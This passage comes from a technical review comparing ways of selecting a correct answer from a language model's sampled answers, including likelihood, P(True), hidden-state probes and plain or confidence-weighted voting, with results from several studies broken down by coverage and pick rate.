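S is whichever scoring method is under test. The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. For the Volvo question, two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The last four rows of this table give K and the chosen answer, first for all six candidates and then without "Volvo Buses", which the researchers had added by hand:

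| Candidate answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
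| K, all six | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| Choice, all six | | BMW | BMW | Volvo Buses or BMW Group | Volvo Buses |
| K, sampled answers only | | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Choice, sampled answers only | | BMW | BMW | BMW Group | Volvo |

Likelihood ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Normalization moves "BMW Group" ahead of "Volvo", which lowers the count to 2. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a high score, 0.980, but gives "BMW Group" the same score. That tie counts as a failure, so P(True) orders 5 pairs correctly, three for "Volvo Buses" and two for "Volvo". A program that breaks ties by position would return whichever of the tied answers came first in its list. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

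The last two rows are the ones relevant to selection. From the sampled answers alone, P(True) wrongly returns "BMW Group", while the probe correctly returns "Volvo". Majority voting would return "BMW", the answer in about three-quarters of the samples. Leaving out "Volvo Buses" also reverses the order of likelihood and P(True) on K. Likelihood looks much better once the pool excludes a correct answer that the model was very unlikely to write.

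The researchers chose this one question as an illustration, but the probe also had the highest average K in all twelve combinations of their three main models and four kinds of question, with P(True) second each time. The probe's average advantage over the best rival score was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. The gap for Llama is small because of P(True), and the probe was much further ahead of the two likelihood scores.

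These averages include gold answers added by hand, which the models had failed to sample for 64% of questions on average. Even without these additions, a higher K need not mean a better choice, because K depends on how a method ranks every wording of the right answer, while selection uses only the top-ranked answer. Gekhman and colleagues give an example with two correct answers, c₁ and c₂, and three wrong ones, w₁, w₂ and w₃. One scoring method ranks them c₁, w₁, w₂, w₃, c₂, and another ranks them w₁, c₁, c₂, w₂, w₃. The first orders three of the six correct-incorrect pairs correctly and returns a correct answer, while the second orders four correctly but returns a wrong answer. (The paper gives these values of K as 3/10 and 4/10, apparently dividing by all ten pairs of answers.)

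### Votes weighted by a score

Voting ignores how plausible each answer looks, and choosing the top score ignores how often each answer appears. A weighted vote uses both:

S(a) = the sum of the scores sᵢ of the samples that give answer a

The scores can come from a probe, from P(True) or from a written confidence rating. In a made-up pool of eight samples, the three rules can each choose a different answer:

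| Answer | Samples | Score of each sample | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Picking the top-scoring sample gives A, the plain vote gives B and the weighted vote gives C. Shyamal and colleagues trained a small neural network on hidden states and used its scores to choose answers. They returned the top-scoring program for coding problems, where correct programs can differ in their text, and also tried a weighted vote for mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer.

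In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) made the balance between score and frequency adjustable. They replaced each score sᵢ with a weight proportional to e^(sᵢ/T), scaled so that the weights sum to 1. T is a temperature applied to the votes, separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes the weights nearly equal, as in plain voting, while a T near zero gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring sample. In the made-up pool, a T of 2 selects B, 0.5 selects C and 0.2 selects A.

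They tested this on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. They used four reasoning benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Each model produced 30 solutions per question, and they estimated accuracy with fewer solutions by repeatedly drawing subsets of the 30. They chose T separately for each model and scoring method, using a tenth of the data. They asked for confidence only after the model had finished a solution, so the plain and weighted votes used the same solutions.

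With 10 samples, the weighted votes compared with plain voting as follows:

| Source of the weights | Samples plain voting needed to match it | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written score, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Written score, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% |

P(True) therefore saved 46% of the samples, but it raised accuracy only slightly at an equal number of samples. Plain voting improves slowly at this point, so it needs many extra samples to match even a slight gain. If plain voting hadn't caught up after 30 samples, the researchers recorded 31, so the figures in the middle column may be too low.

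Choosing the single solution with the highest P(True) did worse than plain voting, by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten. This is probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with an unusually high score, while a vote averages out such errors. The same could happen with a probe, so a test of a probe on reasoning problems should try a weighted vote as well as choosing the top-scoring solution.

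The 0-or-1 written score was the best calibrated of the four but the least useful for voting. It ranked the correct solution higher in only 52.2% of correct-incorrect pairs from the same question, compared with 62.3% for P(True). These percentages are nearly the same measure as K, but they pool pairs across questions, so questions with more pairs count for more.

The choice of T also matters because the scores have different ranges. P(True) lies between 0 and 1, so at T = 1 no sample can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and the result is close to a plain vote. On a scale of 0 to 100, a ten-point difference at T = 1 gives the higher-scoring sample about 22,000 times the weight of the other. With 30 samples, that setting made the vote 2.6% less accurate than plain voting.

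Earlier attempts at weighted voting had shown little benefit. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* found that weighting votes by length-normalized likelihood gave 74.1% accuracy on one benchmark, against 74.4% for a plain vote. Weighting by ordinary likelihood gave only 59.9%, probably because the likelihoods of long solutions differ so widely that a few samples decide the result. Taubenfeld and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to scores that were too similar. A low T corrects this by magnifying the differences between scores.

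The weights in a vote can also come from the model's text alone. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 samples from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks and had the model state its confidence with each answer, as either a verbal level or a score from 0 to 10. Weighting votes by either form of confidence beat plain voting, and the numerical score did best. But the samples for plain voting came from a prompt that didn't ask about confidence, so the prompt could account for part of the difference.

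These results may not carry over to short factual answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two people who didn't know the model's scores look for flaws in 90 solutions. The reviewers found flaws in 67% of the solutions with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. The flaws most closely associated with low confidence were unfinished calculations and results that matched none of the options. Such flaws can't appear in a bare name such as "Caerleon" because it includes no working.

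Two solutions that reach the same result can receive different scores, but samples consisting only of "Caerleon" all produce the same hidden states and therefore the same probe score. The weighted sum for a short answer is therefore its number of samples multiplied by its score. In the Welsh example, Blaenavon would win only if its probe score were more than 29 times Caerleon's.

On the bus question, "BMW" would appear about 761 times in 1,000 samples with a probe score of 0.024, for a total of about 18. "Volvo" would appear about 12 times with a score of 0.080, for a total of about 1. The weighted vote would therefore return "BMW", although choosing by probe score alone had returned the correct answer, "Volvo". With the exponential weights, "Volvo" would win only if T were below about 0.013.

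Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, combined an internal signal with likelihood in a way that has a similar limit. Their signal, D, measures how deep in the network the model's predictions become nearly certain, averaged over the tokens of a solution. It lies between 0 and 1, and on its own it separates correct from incorrect solutions only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They score each solution as

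S = 4 × log P + 5 × D

The second term can change a comparison by at most 5, so it cannot reverse the order of two solutions if one is more than about 3.5 times as likely as the other. This limit suits a weak signal, which then mostly affects choices between solutions with similar likelihoods. But "BMW" was about 63 times as likely as "Volvo", so replacing D with a probe score between 0 and 1 could not have changed the choice.

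## Accuracy gains measured on factual questions

On short factual questions, choosing the answer with the highest probe score has been up to 4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote over the same samples, and up to 3.4 points less accurate. These figures come from three studies with different models and datasets. The probe beat the vote in all five tests on chat models that answered directly. It had no consistent advantage for base models or for models that reason at length before answering.

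### Thirty samples per trivia question

Orgad and colleagues published the first evidence in October 2024. They sampled thirty replies to each TriviaQA question, because further samples seemed to add little. These are the percentages of questions each method answered correctly:

| Model | Greedy | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
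| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 |

The probe did best for the two chat models, but a vote among the sampled answers gained half as much over greedy decoding. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe gained 8 points and the vote gained 4. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe gained 4 points and the vote gained 2. Because a vote needs no labeled answers, the probe's lead over the vote is a better measure of what training a probe adds than its lead over greedy decoding.

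On trivia questions, the probe tied with the vote for the base model Llama-3-8B. For the base model Mistral-7B, it scored 3 points below the vote and slightly below greedy decoding. Orgad and colleagues report these results in an appendix. They write in the main text that selecting with the probe "enhances the LLMs accuracy across all examined tasks", which is true of Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose results the sentence introduces, but not of the base models on trivia.

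Pooled AUROC would not have predicted this, since on TriviaQA it was almost the same for the base models' probes as for the chat models'. The vote may explain the difference. It raised accuracy over a random pick by 11 points for base Mistral and 10 for base Llama, but by only 3 and 4 for their chat versions. The probe helped the base models at least as much as the chat models, with gains over a random pick of 8 points for base Mistral and 10 for base Llama, against 7 and 6 for their chat versions.

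Answers sampled from the base models at temperature 1 were correct 8 or 9 percentage points less often than the models' greedy answers, so sampling seems to produce more stray errors in these models. If those errors are spread over many different names, few can win a vote, but any one could get the highest probe score by chance.

For base models, the probe's failure to improve on the vote was specific to trivia. On arithmetic word problems, the probe for base Mistral-7B chose correctly 60% of the time, against 49% for the vote. On WinoBias, a dataset that tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the probe chose correctly 83% of the time, against 62% for the vote.

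Orgad and colleagues did not test selection by sequence likelihood, so their experiment does not directly rule out that the probe simply finds the most likely answer. For short answers, majority vote is a reasonable substitute for that test. The probe beat majority vote for the chat models, which is some evidence that it measured more than likelihood.

### A thousand samples on harder questions

In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test with a much larger pool of sampled answers and also tested selecting answers by likelihood. They used only the questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in the Wikidata database. They removed questions that had several correct answers or contained the answer.

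This left between 1,683 and 1,770 test questions, depending on the model. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. These are the percentages answered correctly:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random pick | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
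| Sequence likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |

All three are chat models. Greedy decoding answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly, compared with about two-thirds on TriviaQA for models of similar size. Random picks were less accurate, so a selector had to gain about 8 points over them to match greedy decoding. The probe had the highest accuracy for every model. Voting and likelihood were within 0.6 points of each other on all three, as expected for short answers sampled at temperature 1.

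Gekhman and colleagues describe the probe's improvement over greedy decoding as 12%, which is a relative figure. On 1,000 such questions, greedy decoding would get 212 right and the probe 237. The 25 additional correct answers are about 12% of 212, but they raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points and remove about 3% of greedy decoding's errors.

The same gain in percentage points is a larger relative gain when the starting accuracy is low. Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 63% to 71%, a gain of 8 points, or about 13% in relative terms. This removed more than a fifth of the errors.

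Greedy decoding is also the least accurate of these methods, apart from a random pick. Choosing the most likely sample, which requires no training, gains 1.1 points over greedy decoding, compared with 2.5 for the probe. The probe's average lead over likelihood is therefore 1.4 points, or 14 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. Its average lead over the vote is 1.7 points.

Gekhman and colleagues compared each method with greedy decoding by shuffling the questions, dividing them into 200 groups and running a paired t-test. The probe was significantly better than greedy decoding for all three models at the 5% level. They did not report a test of the probe's smaller leads over likelihood or the vote.

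By a rough calculation, the evidence that the probe beats likelihood is reasonable for Llama and Mistral but weak for Gemma. McNemar's test compares two selectors using only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Gemma's 0.5-point lead is about 9 questions out of 1,735, which would be significant only if exactly one selector was right on no more than about 20 questions. That would require the two selectors to agree very closely. The leads for Llama and Mistral, about 32 and 34 questions, would be significant with up to about 260 and 300 such questions, which is a much easier condition to meet.

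Gemma's small gain is also hard to reconcile with the pair-ranking results, where the probe's advantage over the best rival score was largest for Gemma and smallest for Llama. But when the probe was used to select answers, it gained only 1.0 point over greedy decoding for Gemma, compared with 3.3 points for Llama. The two measures can differ because selection depends only on which sampled answer ranks first.

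A difference in the prompts may also have contributed. The prompts for Llama and Mistral included an instruction to output "None" if the model could not answer, while Gemma's did not. If "None", which counts as a wrong answer, was often the most common sample, a vote would return it, whereas a probe could gain accuracy just by ranking it below actual names. This would favor the probe for Llama and Mistral, the two models where it gained most. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar on trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually declined to answer, where the probe still found a correct answer 28% of the time. The effect of the "None" instruction has not been tested.

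### The missing comparison with P(True)

Gekhman and colleagues do not report selection results for P(True), the score from asking the model to judge a proposed answer. This is the most important comparison missing from their study, because P(True) had the second-highest pair-ranking score, after the probe, for every model and kind of question. They had already computed P(True) for every candidate to get the pair-ranking scores, so they could have measured how accurately it selects answers without running the models again.

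The pair-ranking results don't measure how well P(True) would have selected among sampled answers, because they include gold answers that the models never sampled. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave such a gold answer a high score but would have selected a wrong answer from the samples.

In the reasoning tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, choosing the single solution with the highest P(True) also did worse than a plain vote, but short factual answers may behave differently. In the pair-ranking results for Llama, P(True) came much closer to the probe than likelihood did, so it could plausibly account for some of the probe's 1.8-point lead over likelihood in selection.

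Orgad and colleagues compared the probe and P(True) as detectors of errors in greedy answers. On TriviaQA, the better version of P(True) had a pooled AUROC of 0.74 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both about 0.1 below the probe's. However, a good pooled AUROC does not guarantee good selection among sampled answers, as the results for the base models showed.

The average lead of 1.4 points is therefore measured against likelihood, and it may overstate how much a trained probe improves on the best method that needs no training.

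### Models that reason before answering

Xi and colleagues reported the least favorable results for the probe in September 2026. They tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, two models that write out their reasoning before giving a short answer. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions that people typed into Google), and SimpleQA-Verified (short questions that are hard for language models).

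They trained each model's probe on answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, so the other three benchmarks also tested how well it carried over to new data. Their vote ignored superficial differences in wording. With 32 samples per question, the percentages correct were as follows. The column for a single sample gives the average accuracy from a separate set of ten samples per question:

| Model and benchmark | Single sample | Majority vote | Probe | Probe minus vote |
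|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 30.6 | 31.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 44.0 | 49.2 | 45.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 | −0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | −1.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 23.7 | 23.1 | −0.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 37.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 | +0.1 |
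| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 | −0.6 |

Both selectors improved on a single sample in every case. The probe beat the vote in three of the eight comparisons, lost in five, and was about half a point behind on average. Xi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, and with 1,000 questions per benchmark, a difference of less than one point represents fewer than ten questions. Most of the comparisons are therefore consistent with no difference between the selectors. The clearest exception is Qwen3-14B on NQ-open, where the vote got about 34 more questions right.

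Increasing the number of samples per question from ten to 32 changed the Qwen probe's accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on any of the four datasets, and accuracy fell on two of them. With ten samples, the probe chose correctly on 77.2% of TriviaQA questions, 31.0% of EntityQuestions, 46.3% of NQ-open and 7.6% of SimpleQA-Verified.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the result either. Xi and colleagues tried all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, and accuracy on NQ-open ranged from 43.1% to 47.1%. Even the best layer, picked after seeing the results, was less accurate than the vote. The probe also did very well on the usual measure, with a pooled AUROC of 0.948 on TriviaQA, higher than any of the probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on that dataset. This fits Xi and colleagues' conclusion that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. They note that Servedio and colleagues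 (2025) also found that internal states are only weak guides to which of a model's own samples is correct.

In the same paper, Xi and colleagues tested confidence scores both for choosing a single answer and for weighting a vote. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-14B to write the probe's score as its stated confidence, then sampled 16 answers to each TriviaQA question from the new model. The answer with the highest stated confidence was correct 77.75% of the time, compared with 78.59% for a plain vote and 79.05% for a vote weighted by confidence.

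The weighted vote leads the plain vote by less than half a point, so the difference may not be real. Still, weighting can draw on more information here than with bare names, because two samples with the same answer can have different scores.

### What could explain the disagreement

The papers' results differ by a few points, which is less than their conclusions suggest. On TriviaQA, the probe's lead over the vote was 4 and 2 points for the chat models, and 0.7 and −1.1 points for the reasoning models. On questions from EntityQuestions, it was 1.1 to 2.3 points for the chat models, and 0.9 and −0.6 points for the reasoning models. The papers also used different models, prompts and graders, and different selections of questions from EntityQuestions.

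Several features of the method changed at the same time:

| | Orgad and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the reply | Free text | Name only | Reasoning, then a short answer |
| What the probe reads | Last token of the exact answer | State after the whole answer | Last token before the answer |
| Training data | One greedy answer per question | One right and one wrong answer per question | About one sampled answer per question |
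| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The choice of token is the only one of these differences that any of the three studies tested directly. Xi and colleagues read the hidden state just before the answer begins. In a model that replies immediately, this state would be the same for every sample and so useless for choosing between them, but in a reasoning model each sample reaches that point through different reasoning, and the answer often already appears in that reasoning.

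They compared seven positions, including the last token of the answer, and chose this one because only it was stable across models, datasets and temperatures. It also always scored close to the best of the seven. The choice of token therefore probably explains little of the disagreement, although they don't report selection accuracy for each position.

The change of dataset is unlikely to explain why the probe trained on TriviaQA nearly tied with voting on NQ-open, because the two methods also nearly tied on new TriviaQA questions.

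Training on pairs could explain some of the difference between the results of Gekhman and colleagues and those for the reasoning models. Yudin's results with a ranking loss also suggest that the training method matters. But none of the three studies trained probes both ways and compared the answers they chose from the same samples. Training on pairs can't explain the lead that Orgad and colleagues found for chat models, because Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on single answers, much as Xi and colleagues did.

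Reasoning before the answer is a more plausible cause, because a model that writes at length can compare several possible answers and choose one, and so may already do some of the selection itself. This would leave fewer cases in which the model writes a different answer from the one its hidden states indicate.

Xi and colleagues found some support for this idea when they searched Qwen3-14B's reasoning on 1,000 TriviaQA questions for the gold answer or a known alternative name. One of these appeared in 76.4% of samples, and the final answer was correct in 89.1% of those, compared with only 19.6% of the rest. So in about 8% of all samples, the model mentioned the correct answer but finished with a wrong one. Most of its errors occurred when the correct answer had not come up in the reasoning.

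This analysis doesn't establish that reasoning removes the probe's advantage. A string search can miss valid wordings, and a name can appear in the reasoning without being a serious candidate for the answer. The analysis also doesn't measure how a probe would have done on the same questions without reasoning. None of the three studies ran the direct test, which would be to sample from one model with and without reasoning, train a probe for each condition, and compare each probe with a vote.

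Temperature may also matter. Xi and colleagues sampled at 0.6 instead of 1 and limited each step to the 20 most likely tokens, then to the smallest group of those that made up 95% of the probability. These settings can remove the rare correct answers that give a probe an advantage over a vote.

On the Welsh town question, for example, the 95% rule would exclude Blaenavon if the choice depended on a single token, because the token for Caerleon would have more than 95% of the probability. In a reasoning model, the choice depends on many tokens, so the exclusion would be less absolute.

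None of these studies measured how the probe's lead over the vote changes with sampling temperature. Orgad and colleagues tried lower temperatures and report that the answers were generally less truthful, but they don't compare selectors at those settings. Xi and colleagues varied the temperature of the samples used for fine-tuning, then evaluated the resulting models at 0.6. But a lack of correct answers in the pool can't be the whole explanation. On TriviaQA, a perfect selector choosing from Qwen3-14B's 32 samples would have been right 87.9% of the time, about 10 points more often than the probe.

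## How the gain depends on the sampled answers

A selector can choose a correct answer only if the candidate pool contains one. If the pool has none, only different samples can help. If the selector doesn't choose a correct answer that is in the pool, a better selector would help, but more samples might not.

### Coverage and pick rate

To separate these two kinds of failure, accuracy can be written as a product:

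accuracy = coverage × pick rate

Coverage is the share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer, which is also the accuracy of a perfect selector. The pick rate is the share of those questions on which the selector returns a correct answer.

With 1,000 samples per question, coverage in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues averaged 44.3%. The pick rates below are arithmetic, each selector's published accuracy divided by coverage. All figures are percentages:

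| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Pick rate, random pick | 37 | 32 | 23 | 30 |
| Pick rate, majority vote | 54 | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| Pick rate, sequence likelihood | 53 | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Pick rate, probe | 57 | 57 | 48 | 53 |

On average, the probe selected a correct answer for 23.7% of questions. For another 20.6%, it selected a wrong answer even though a correct one had been sampled. The remaining 55.7% had no correct sample, and these questions account for nearly three-quarters of the errors.

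Gemma had the highest coverage of the three models and the lowest pick rate with every selector. A shortage of correct samples therefore can't explain why the probe helped Gemma so little.

These pick rates probably include some questions that no selector could get wrong. On about 8% of questions, all the sampled answers were correct, and Gekhman and colleagues left those questions out of their pair-ranking analysis. If the pick rates do include them, the probe picked a correct answer on about 43% of the questions with both right and wrong sampled answers, compared with 39% for the vote and 15% for a random pick.

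The same arithmetic for the reasoning models that Xi and colleagues tested, with 32 samples per question, gives these percentages:

| Model and benchmark | Coverage | Pick rate, vote | Pick rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 87.9 | 88 | 89 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 44.7 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 69.5 | 71 | 66 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA-Verified | 24.6 | 31 | 30 |
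| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 84.4 | 86 | 85 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 36.3 | 65 | 64 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 63.1 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 26.2 | 30 | 27 |

On TriviaQA, about 12 in every 100 questions had no correct sample, and on another 10 the Qwen probe chose a wrong answer over a correct one. On SimpleQA-Verified, three-quarters of the questions had no correct sample, and the probe chose a wrong answer on more than two-thirds of the rest.

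Pick rates from pools of different sizes are not comparable. A correct name that turns up once in 1,000 samples raises coverage as much as one that turns up 900 times, but it is much harder to select. This may partly explain why pick rates on EntityQuestions are higher for the reasoning models, with 32 samples, than for the chat models, with 1,000.

### Adding the missing answer by hand

Gekhman and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy when the candidates always included a correct answer. Wherever the model had not sampled the gold answer, they added it and reranked the candidates with the probe. Average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. Adding a correct candidate can't turn a right choice into a wrong one, so no new errors offset this gain.

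They conclude that reranking can't achieve a substantial further improvement because the model fails to generate some correct answers. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the gold answer a probability below 1%.

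In the same experiment, every question had a correct candidate, but the probe chose a correct one only 32% of the time. Accuracy would have been 53% if the probe had matched its earlier rate of picking a correct answer when one was available. The questions that a model never answers correctly are evidently harder for the probe too. If the entire gain came from questions where the model had sampled no correct answer, the probe found the added answer on only about 15% of them.

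The gain also varied by model. It was 11.9 percentage points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma, so better sampling would do little for Gemma without a better probe.

One reason to doubt the result is that the researchers added only correct names. The gold answer's wording comes from a dataset, while the model wrote every other candidate. A probe that gave higher scores to full official names, such as "Volvo Buses", would therefore appear to recognize facts. Adding wrong names from the same dataset would test for this.

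### Correct answers that are lucky guesses

Coverage also overstates how often a selector could reasonably find the correct answer. With enough samples, a model can name the right record label just by guessing common ones. There would then be no particular reason to expect its hidden states to mark that answer as correct.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage guessing alone can produce. Their baseline ignores the details of the question. For example, to guess where someone was born, it lists the k most frequent answers to birthplace questions in the training set, and it succeeds if the correct place is on the list. They compared the baseline's k guesses with k samples from a model, using 128 questions from EntityQuestions and 128 math problems.

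On EntityQuestions, a list of guesses covered more questions than the model's samples did once k was large enough. Combining the list with a few samples covered more than either alone. Some kinds of question were very hard for the models but had few possible answers, most of which appeared in the training set.

On the math problems, 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B covered 97% and 1,000 guesses covered 73%. Ten samples followed by 990 guesses covered 91%. To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues express the model's advantage as a share of what guessing leaves uncovered:

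normalized coverage = (model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

For Llama-3-70B, that is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. Several smaller models scored below zero, which means they did worse than the list.

This baseline has an advantage over sampling because the items on a list are all different, while samples repeat. It would probably do worse on the questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, since they chose relations with many possible answers. They nonetheless suggest that guessing could explain some of the gap between their probe and a perfect selector. A pick rate of 100% is therefore not a realistic target, though nobody has measured what a realistic one would be.

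Researchers can check whether a correct math answer was luck by reading the working, but an answer that is only a name has no working to read. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, which is weak at math, and found faulty reasoning behind nine. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), however, reports sound reasoning in over 90% of the graded correct solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school-level problems.

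### Where the probe wins and where it loses

Even among covered questions, the probe's advantage over a vote depends heavily on how the samples divide. Orgad and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions by the pattern of answers in their thirty samples:

- **Mostly correct:** at least half the samples are right, but not all.
- **Mostly wrong:** one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples.
- **Two competing answers:** a right and a wrong answer each occur at least five times, and their counts differ by no more than five.
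- **Many answers:** the pool holds more than ten different answers.

Their example of two competing answers is the question of which letter appears in none of the fifty US state names. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, Q, fifteen times and X fifteen times. Asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave more than twenty different names. It gave the correct name, Frederick Forsyth, once and the most frequent wrong name four times.

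These are the percentages of questions that each method answered correctly with that model:

| Pool | Greedy | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mostly correct | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, right one present | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
| Mostly wrong, right answer present | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
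| Right answer absent | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote's 99% and 0% follow almost automatically from how the researchers defined the pools. If at least half the samples are correct, the vote is nearly always correct, and if one wrong answer fills half the pool, the vote returns it. The probe's column is more informative. The probe picks a wrong answer over a correct majority in about one in ten mostly correct pools, and it picks a correct answer over a wrong majority in about half of the wrong-majority pools that contain a correct answer.

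Whether the probe beats the vote therefore depends on the mix of questions. Setting the other pools aside, the probe's accuracy is 53 points higher than the vote's on mostly wrong pools that contain the right answer, and 10 points lower on mostly correct pools. These gains and losses balance when there are about five mostly correct pools for each mostly wrong one. In a test set with 50 mostly correct pools and five mostly wrong ones, the probe would get two or three fewer questions right than the vote. With fifteen mostly wrong pools, it would get about three more right.

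On arithmetic word problems, the tradeoff favored the probe much more. The same model's probe was only 4 points less accurate than the vote when most sampled answers were correct, and 82 points more accurate when most were wrong but at least one was right. Overall, the probe was 70% accurate, compared with 57% for the vote.

The trade-off was worse for the base version of Mistral-7B on trivia. The probe lost 9 points in mostly correct pools and gained only 27 in mostly wrong ones. In pools with many answers, the probe was right 38% of the time and the vote 42%. This fits the earlier suggestion about scattered errors in base models.

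The breakdown also helps explain why the chat version of Mistral gained so much over greedy decoding. In mostly correct pools, its greedy answer was right only 88% of the time, so choosing by probe score, which was right 89% of the time, did not reduce accuracy. The base model's greedy answer was right in 98% of such pools, and choosing by probe score reduced accuracy by 7 points.

Using the vote on mostly correct pools and the probe on mostly wrong ones would improve the results, but the two kinds of pool look the same without the gold answer. A pool with 29 votes for Caerleon, a wrong answer, looks like one with 29 votes for a correct town. Pools with many different answers are easy to recognize by counting, and the probe did better on them for both chat models, by 18 points for Mistral and 12 for Llama.

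Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of pool to predict that type from the hidden states of the greedy answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.84 for pools with many different answers and 0.82 for consistently correct ones, but only 0.67 for consistently wrong ones. The prediction is weakest for one of the types where switching from voting to the probe would help most. Even knowing the type would not guarantee a gain from switching, because some consistently wrong pools contain no right answer.

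### How many answers to sample

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a pool of N samples holds at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the model has a 1 in 30 chance of answering Blaenavon, that answer will appear in 64% of pools of thirty samples and 97% of pools of a hundred. An answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance will appear in only 3% of pools of thirty and 63% of pools of a thousand.

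Across a whole dataset, coverage climbs quickly at first, as the model produces its fairly likely correct answers, and then slowly, because the remaining ones are rare. Orgad and colleagues found that coverage leveled off at around thirty samples for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Gekhman and colleagues sampled far more answers from Mistral on harder questions. For questions about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added new answers with a combined probability of only 0.003, so almost all of those samples were repeats or answers that the model very rarely gives.

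Plotting this curve doesn't require a new experiment for each pool size. If a question has N samples, c of them correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct answer is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from N. For the Welsh town question, with one correct answer in thirty, a subset of ten contains Blaenavon exactly a third of the time. Averaging this over all questions gives coverage at k. Repeatedly drawing subsets and scoring the probe's choices gives its accuracy at the same sizes.

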